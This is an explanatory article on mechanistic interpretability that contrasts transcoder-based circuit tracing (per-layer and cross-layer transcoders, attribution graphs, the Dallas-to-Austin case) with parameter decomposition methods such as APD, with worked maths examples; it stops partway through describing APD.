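# Parameter decomposition and transcoder-based circuit tracing: two ways to find the mechanisms of a neural network

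## Weights, activations and circuits: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A language model computes with millions to trillions of learned numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text well. The result is a working program that nobody can read. To study it, researchers first have to divide it into parts small enough to understand, and they have proposed two main ways to do this. One is to train a substitute for some of the model's layers that is sparse, meaning that only a few of its parts are active at once, and to trace how those parts influence each other. The other is to split the model's own learned numbers into many simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input.

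### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector has 768 entries in the small model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds the result to them. At any depth, the vector at a token position is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, a view of transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

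Two kinds of layer take turns. Slightly simplified from the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one attention layer followed by one MLP layer does this to the residual stream $x$ at a token position:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \text{attn}_h(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

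The attention layer moves information between token positions. To predict "her" after "the princess lost", a model needs information from the position of "princess" at the position of "lost", and only attention can move it there. The layer has several heads that run in parallel. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how strongly one position draws on each earlier one. A value matrix and an output matrix determine what information is moved.

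The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector (3,072 entries in the model above), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 entries. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

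The entries of all these matrices are the weights, or parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The vectors that flow through the matrices are the activations, which the model computes anew for every input. *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its 2026 work, loosely compares activations to a model's "thoughts" and weights to its "code". A researcher who finds only that the activation at "princess" encodes femaleness still doesn't know which weights put that information there or which ones later use it. The weights alone determine everything the model can do, but not which inputs it will receive.

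### What a rank-one matrix does

The simplest matrix that does anything at all is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$. With $u = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 2)$:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 6\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $P$ takes the dot product of an input with $v = (1, 2)$ and multiplies $u = (3, 1)$ by the result. The input $(1, 1)$ has dot product 3 with $v$, so the output is $(9, 3)$. The input $(2, -1)$ has dot product 0, so the output is zero. Every output is a multiple of $u$, and it depends on the input only through the dot product with $v$. Researchers say that $P$ "reads" the direction $v$ and "writes" the direction $u$.

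Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and there are endlessly many such sums. Here are three for the same matrix $W$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

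The last sum has three pieces, although $W$ has only two rows and two columns. The arithmetic alone doesn't favour any of the three sums, but the inputs can. On the input $(1, -1)$, the middle sum needs only its second piece, because the first contributes nothing, while the top sum needs both of its pieces. On the input $(1, 0)$, the top sum needs only one piece and the middle sum needs two. If inputs like $(1, -1)$ are common and inputs like $(1, 0)$ never occur, the middle sum gives the shorter account of what $W$ does in practice.

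A method that divides weights needs a further criterion to choose among the possible divisions, and it needs data to apply that criterion. The usual criterion is that few pieces should be necessary on any one input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a tighter constraint, tying each piece to something identifiable in the activations that it reads or writes.

### Superposition, and the trouble with neurons and heads

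A transformer is made of neurons, attention heads and layers. Many of the neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which makes it harder to understand the network by working out what each part does. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects evidence of this, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues of a small language model, whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

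One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with tiny networks trained to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, with some interference between them.

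Superposition is useful when features seldom occur together, as is the case for a great many facts about the world. Suppose five features are represented by directions of length one, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading the bottleneck along all five directions gives 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far corners. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying a ReLU leaves only the active feature. If two features with one corner between them are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for the inactive feature between them is 0.62, so the network would recover the wrong feature.

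Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks to compute absolute values in superposition. They said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, a neuron is a poor unit of explanation, because several features share it and each feature is spread across many neurons.

Attention heads have a related problem, since a single computation may be spread over several of them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that this happens with both heads and whole layers. They concede that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, but argue that it would be needlessly long and made of parts with no single meaning.

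### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is the small part of a network's computation that is responsible for one behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are units, such as neurons or pieces of weight matrices, and whose edges represent the influence of one unit on another. The standard test of a circuit is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Researchers can also partially ablate a piece of a weight matrix by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1.

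Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used such a test to challenge the view that neurons are poor units for describing circuits. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model prefers "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, by estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 further pairs, they kept only the top units and mean-ablated the rest. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons examined the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons inside it, which makes circuits about a hundred times larger. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

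This is good evidence that neuron circuits need not be impractically large, at least for a narrow grammatical task. It bears less on polysemanticity, since each of the 200 neurons could still do several jobs elsewhere. But Arora and colleagues also report small groups of neurons with a clear role, such as mapping a city to its state, so the neuron remains a serious baseline for both newer methods.

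Researchers compare methods partly by L0 and cross-entropy loss. L0 is the number of parts active at a token position, and a lower L0 means a shorter explanation. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability is one half and 0 if it is 1. When researchers replace part of a model with a simplified version, the rise in cross-entropy measures how much predictive ability the replacement loses.

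Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models' predictions directly:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability from the simplified version. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the simplified version gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. KL divergence can detect differences that cross-entropy misses, because a simplified model may match the original's average performance while succeeding and failing in different places.

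### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

If superposition packs many sparse features into few dimensions, a second, wider network might be able to learn to unpack them. This is the idea behind sparse dictionary learning, whose best-known tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector of latents, $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, and then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by those latents. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of latent activity, so only a few latents are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can name. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) points to large public collections of SAEs, such as Gemma Scope, which cover many layers and several sizes of model. An SAE describes what an activation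 contains, but not how the network computed it. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates another latent after an MLP layer. An experiment on one sentence can establish that link for that sentence, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect. They addressed this with the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input.

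### Two camps

One of the two programmes builds on transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders and trace circuits through the resulting replacement model. They acknowledge that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original, and they run perturbation experiments to check. The same concern motivates the other programme, parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a substitute has a different mathematical form from the original network, which makes it hard to relate the explanation back to the weights, and therefore hard to edit the model precisely or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data.

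Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, so it needs no substitute, and the pieces add up to the original. This is a weak guarantee, however, because all three sums for $W$ above are exact and yet give different accounts of what $W$ does. Researchers therefore train a second network alongside the pieces to predict each piece's causal importance, meaning how much the computation at a given token position depends on it. Much of the case for parameter decomposition depends on how well those predictions survive deliberate attempts to break them.

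Work on transcoders comes mainly from Anthropic and an open-source community around it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published their paper in June 2024, and Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* followed on 27 March 2025. By September 2025, researchers were also using the method in biology. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to networks trained on data from individual cells.

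Research on parameter decomposition began at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in a June 2025 paper of the same name. By then all three were at Goodfire, though Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first version applied to a whole language model, is dated April 2026, and Goodfire announced it on 5 May. In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* introduced a variant that needs less compute because it recovers only the mechanisms the network uses on a chosen set of data.

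Researchers working on the two methods discuss their work with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Chris Olah of Anthropic for a long correspondence, and Ameisen for detailed technical discussion. The methods are also not entirely separate. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida set out a framework for decomposing weights in which the transcoder is a special case.

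## The case for replacement models: tracing circuits with transcoders

With SAEs, researchers cannot establish in general how strongly one latent drives another across an MLP layer, as the Polish surnames example illustrates. The usual estimate multiplies the earlier latent's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the later latent's activation changes as the earlier one grows. This gradient depends on which of the layer's neurons are active, which varies between inputs, so an estimate for one input may be wrong for another. A replacement model replaces the neurons with latents whose connections researchers can calculate from their weights.

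### One transcoder per layer

The per-layer transcoder (PLT) that Dunefsky and colleagues studied in 2024 is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, much wider than the layer it stands in for. Given the MLP layer's input $x$, it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the activations of the latents. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which is the direction it reads, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is the direction it writes. A latent is therefore much like a rank-one matrix with a ReLU in the middle. Training minimises

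$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises any difference from the real layer's output. The second is the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

Take a latent $i$ in one layer and a latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token position. Whatever $i$ wrote is still in the residual stream when $j$ reads. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

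$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{same for every input}}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of $j$. If $d_i = (1, 2)$ and $e_j = (3, -1)$, the dot product is 1 whatever the text. When $i$ is active at strength 4 it contributes 4, and when it is inactive it contributes nothing. A researcher can rank all the earlier latents that could drive $j$ without running the model at all. For influence that passes through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's value and output matrices, which are fixed, and its attention score, which depends on the input.

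The fixed part can show what a latent responds to. Multiplying a latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out the function of randomly chosen latents without looking at any text that activates them. In their most detailed case, the latent's connections led back to semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973. They guessed that the latent fires on the semicolon between two references in an academic citation, and the examples they then looked up included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Withholding the examples makes the test demanding, because a researcher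 who has already seen them can easily find a circuit to match.

The transcoders did about as well as SAEs on ordinary measures. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable. They also tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model has to continue with a later year. A handful of transcoder latents in one layer recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. But even the whole transcoder performed worse than the original layer.

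### Letting a latent write to later layers

Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes what a latent can write to. As Ameisen and colleagues define it, a latent at layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ there, and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every layer after it:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

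JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The estimate $\hat{y}^\ell$ of one layer's output is thus a joint product of latents from that layer and all earlier ones, which means that all the layers have to train together. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

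where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a latent that is already strongly active pays almost nothing for becoming more active, and the penalty comes close to counting active latents. Including the decoder length stops the CLT from evading the penalty with tiny activations and huge decoder vectors.

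The extra decoders are useful because language models repeat the same information across layers. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a piece of information has to grow with it or it will have little effect on later layers. PLTs represent this with a similar latent in each layer, each one activating the next. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1 that write directly to all the later layers. In an example pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

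Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where one missing latent breaks the chain. But if the target model does pass "Copenhagen" along step by step, the CLT's account leaves those steps out and is mechanistically unfaithful to that extent.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. These are the figures for the largest CLT on each:

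| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active latents per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

Ameisen and colleagues then ran the 18-layer model with every MLP layer replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Its most likely next token matched the target model's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the target model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the result more broadly, as half of prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, but the replacement model is still far from being able to stand in for the original unaided.

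### Matching the target model on one prompt

To close the gap, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They first run the target model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each head draws on each position) and its normalisation denominators. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the transformer divides the vector by a number that reflects its size, and this number is the denominator. They then freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values and replace the MLP layers with the CLT. At every layer and token position, an error node adds the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's output. If the real MLP output is $(4, 1)$ and the CLT gives $(3.5, 1.2)$, the error node adds $(0.5, -0.2)$.

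The local replacement model now matches the target model's activations and output exactly. It would match even if the CLT were badly trained, because the error nodes correct whatever the CLT gets wrong. The test of the CLT is therefore how much of the output depends on latents and how much on errors.

Freezing also helps make the influence of one latent on another linear. In a transformer, the MLP neurons, the computation of attention patterns, and normalisation all make this influence nonlinear. The local replacement model replaces the neurons with the CLT and holds the other two constant, so only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices remain between a decoder vector and a later encoder vector. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the analysis shows what information a head moved to a position but not why the head attended there.

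An attribution graph records these linear effects. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and the sum runs over the layers where the source writes before the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ sums the contributions of every route from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target. A route may go straight along the residual stream or through attention heads, in which case its contribution is multiplied by their frozen attention weights and their value and output matrices.

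Suppose a latent has activation 2 and, per unit of activation, writes $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the next. A later latent at the same position reads $(1, 2)$. Ignoring attention and normalisation, the two dot products are 1 and 1.5, so the edge between the latents is $2 \times (1 + 1.5) = 5$. If the later latent were at another position, and the only route there were a head with attention weight 0.4 that copies the vector unchanged, the edge would be $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. The input to any latent, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace a path back past one.

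Like a PLT, a CLT has connections that are the same for every prompt, but they are harder to use than the 2024 results might suggest. Because millions of latents share one residual stream, almost every pair has some connection. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections join latents that were never active together in their data, so these connections probably have no effect in practice. When they looked only at latents active on two-digit addition problems, they found a clearer structure. For example, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds latents for sums ending in 5. Most of what the method has found comes from graphs of single prompts.

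### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1. They call the resulting matrix $A$ and compute

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The term $A^2$ covers all paths of two steps, $A^3$ all paths of three steps, and so on, so $B$ measures the total influence of one node on another along every path. If a latent supplies 0.5 of the input to an output token, and a word in the prompt supplies 0.4 of the input to that latent, the path from the word through the latent supplies $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ of the token's input. The algorithm keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically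 leaves a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents rather than errors. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt, with the rest starting at error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error, averaged with more weight on the nodes that matter most. In one example, a CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the PLT graph for the same prompt scored 0.37 and 0.78. CLTs also scored higher on average over 260 prompts. Pruning lowers the scores because deleted nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

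Fifty-five nodes are still a lot to take in, and many have nearly the same function. Researchers therefore sort related latents into groups by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method good enough for all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

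### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the 30-million-latent CLT. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

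The graph contained both. "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, the word "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital, and these two groups together activated latents that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by intervening on Claude itself. They changed the activations of a group of latents, calculated the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, fixed the outputs at those values, and let the model compute the remaining layers as usual. Inhibiting the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but left the capital-naming latents mostly unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the capital-naming latents, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

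In the most direct test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" latents in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Some results of this kind are uninformative. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is nearly certain to appear, because the experimenter adds a known vector and measures it with another known vector. Later effects, especially a change in the model's answer, could fail to appear, so "Sacramento" is good evidence. Such results require strong interventions. To inhibit a group, researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value, since setting it to zero often changes too little.

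Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Predictions were much less accurate for latents many layers downstream.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the Dallas case is a success they chose to publish. They informally estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they think even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Sometimes the error nodes hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, but they could not find out what had triggered the refusal because almost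 every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

### Replications and improvements

Other groups have since reproduced the method on models that anyone can download. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint results on Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can generate attribution graphs. Visitors had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of publication. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe two open-source libraries in these results, Circuit Tracer and Attribute. Circuit Tracer supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt about the state containing Dallas again produced "Texas" latents followed by "Austin" latents, along with the shortcut.

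Goodfire, whose researchers now lead the work on parameter decomposition, used CLTs to revisit the year-comparison task in GPT-2. It found latents that respond only to a narrow range of years and promote larger numbers. It also found one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The joint report points out that a graph records only one execution. One graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but a researcher has to study many to learn how the model adds in general.

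The joint report also found that CLTs generally achieved better replacement scores on GPT-2 small than PLTs with about the same number of parameters, although the gap was not large. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference between the two in an image model, so the advantage of CLTs may not extend beyond language.

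Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues got a more surprising negative result when they fine-tuned a set of transcoders so that the whole replacement model would match GPT-2's predictions more closely. The match improved, with the KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but at least in this experiment the graphs became slightly less complete, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

Work in 2026 has mostly gone into making CLTs easier to train, since they need far more parameters than PLTs with the same number of latents. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library that covers the whole process, and used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama. These are higher than the figures in Anthropic's example, but both the models and the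 CLTs differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which CLT is better.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, used a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They found that the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the first or last ones. With ten latents active in every layer, the CLT failed to explain 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method instead pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 with the strongest effect at each token position. In the trained CLT, layer 16 received about 14 latents on average and the last layer received fewer than one.

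The reallocation helped only slightly, reducing average unexplained variance from 27.64% to 27.07%. The improvement over Anthropic's JumpReLU design was larger, since that design left 32.17% unexplained while using 452 latents. But 41% of the JumpReLU version's latents had stopped activating, compared with 3% in the new one. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had found that JumpReLU worked best for their CLTs on GPT-2, but warned that it takes careful tuning. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the new method being easier to tune, which is useful when each attempt is expensive. Zhuo and colleagues have released the weights of their CLT.

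*DifFRACT* (2026) also applies the method to image generation, using transcoders to trace circuits in the text-to-image model FLUX.1. It finds that the transcoders balance sparsity against accuracy at least as well as SAEs do.

### Why use a substitute at all?

The first argument for transcoders is that people can interpret their latents. A researcher can give a latent a rough label by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, and language models can rate latents automatically to do the same check on a large scale. CLT latents scored higher than PLT latents on both of the ratings that Ameisen and colleagues used, and both scored much higher than the target model's own neurons, even after the researchers discarded weak neuron activations. Linear edges let a researcher add up the influences on a latent without untangling how they interact.

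The second argument is that the method can find things nobody thought to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. But in the poem they traced, the first line ended in "grab it", and latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. They then activated latents for other words at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. A researcher who already suspected this kind of planning could have tested for it with simpler tools. Training the CLT takes a lot of resources up front, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that the main mechanism in a good graph can then become clear within ten minutes, and the overall picture within an hour or two.

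They could also do this on a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. This matters for safety work because behaviours such as planning or refusing harmful requests may be absent or much cruder in a small research model.

Tests on the target model, like the one with Sacramento, fairly answer the objection that a graph describes only a substitute, at least for the mechanisms that researchers test. These tests don't help with a mechanism that the CLT has no latents for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues concede that a safety audit with their present tools could easily miss the computation that mattered. They describe the method as a stepping stone and expect that cross-layer transcoders will not be the best way to describe models in the long run.

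## The case for decomposing weights: from attribution-based to stochastic decomposition

A transcoder is trained only on an MLP layer's inputs and outputs, so the same transcoder would fit two layers with different weights if they gave the same outputs on the training data. Proponents of parameter decomposition object that this leaves the weights unexplained. They argue that activations are the results of a network's mechanisms, and that describing the results in finer detail doesn't divide up the mechanisms themselves.

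Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in the weights because that is where training puts them. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector, $\theta^*$, and propose that each mechanism is a vector of the same length and that the mechanisms add up to $\theta^*$. Each mechanism does part of what the network does, whereas a vector of zeros does nothing and $\theta^*$ does everything. A mechanism can have nonzero entries in any number of neurons, heads and layers, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance where it is.

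Suppose a network has a mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Weakening this mechanism should change the output on prompts that require the fact, and deleting it should have no effect on other prompts. Parameter decomposition searches for vectors that behave this way.

The approach also suggests a definition of a feature, which researchers who study activations have struggled to provide. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include "cat or car", while counting only properties that people can interpret would exclude concepts people don't have yet. Braun and colleagues propose that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so "cat or car" would count only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to it.

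Braun and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle about SAEs. In one SAE, the latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to latents for physics, German topics and famous people. SAE training treats these latents as separate units, which leaves the similarity unexplained. Braun and colleagues think it arises because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything that points in the physics direction. Their experiments on toy networks don't test this conjecture.

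### What makes a decomposition a good one

Braun and colleagues set three requirements for the components. They must add up to the target model's weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be necessary on any one input (minimality), and each should involve few layers and have matrices of low rank (simplicity). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

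They derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the thing to describe is what the network does on one input. With $C$ components to choose from, it takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name one of them. Suppose it takes another $\alpha$ bits to record how much each of its rank-one pieces contributes. The description length for input $x$ is then

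$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \text{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$.

This formula also determines when two pieces should be merged into one component. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, naming a component takes 10 bits and each unit of rank adds 8. Two active rank-one pieces take 36 bits as separate components and 26 bits as one, so merging saves 10 bits. When only one piece is active, merging adds 8 bits, because the merged component still takes 26 bits and the single piece would take 18. Merging therefore lowers the average number of bits if both pieces are active on more than 44% of the inputs that activate either.

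A larger $\alpha$ raises the threshold, and in the limit every component has rank one. When $\alpha = 0$, the shortest description has a single component, the entire network. The researcher has to choose $\alpha$, so the principle doesn't determine by itself how finely to divide a network.

Faithfulness and minimality also don't rule out every bad decomposition. For example, $P_1$ could be an unrelated network that gives the same outputs as the target model, with $P_2 = \theta^* - P_1$. The two components would add up to the target's weights exactly, and $P_1$ alone would be sufficient on every input, but neither would describe how the target model works.

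Braun and colleagues close the loophole by requiring the output to stay the same when the inactive components are ablated partially and in any combination. With $P_2$ at half strength, the weights lie midway between those of two unrelated networks, and such a network will usually produce nonsense.

All of this rests on the assumption of parameter linearity, which is that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in its weights. Existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition satisfy this assumption, but whether real networks do is an open empirical question.

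### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

APD starts with a chosen number of components, each with as many entries as the target model has weights. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs, and estimate from gradients how much each component affects the output.
2. Keep the components with the highest estimates across the batch, and set the others to zero.
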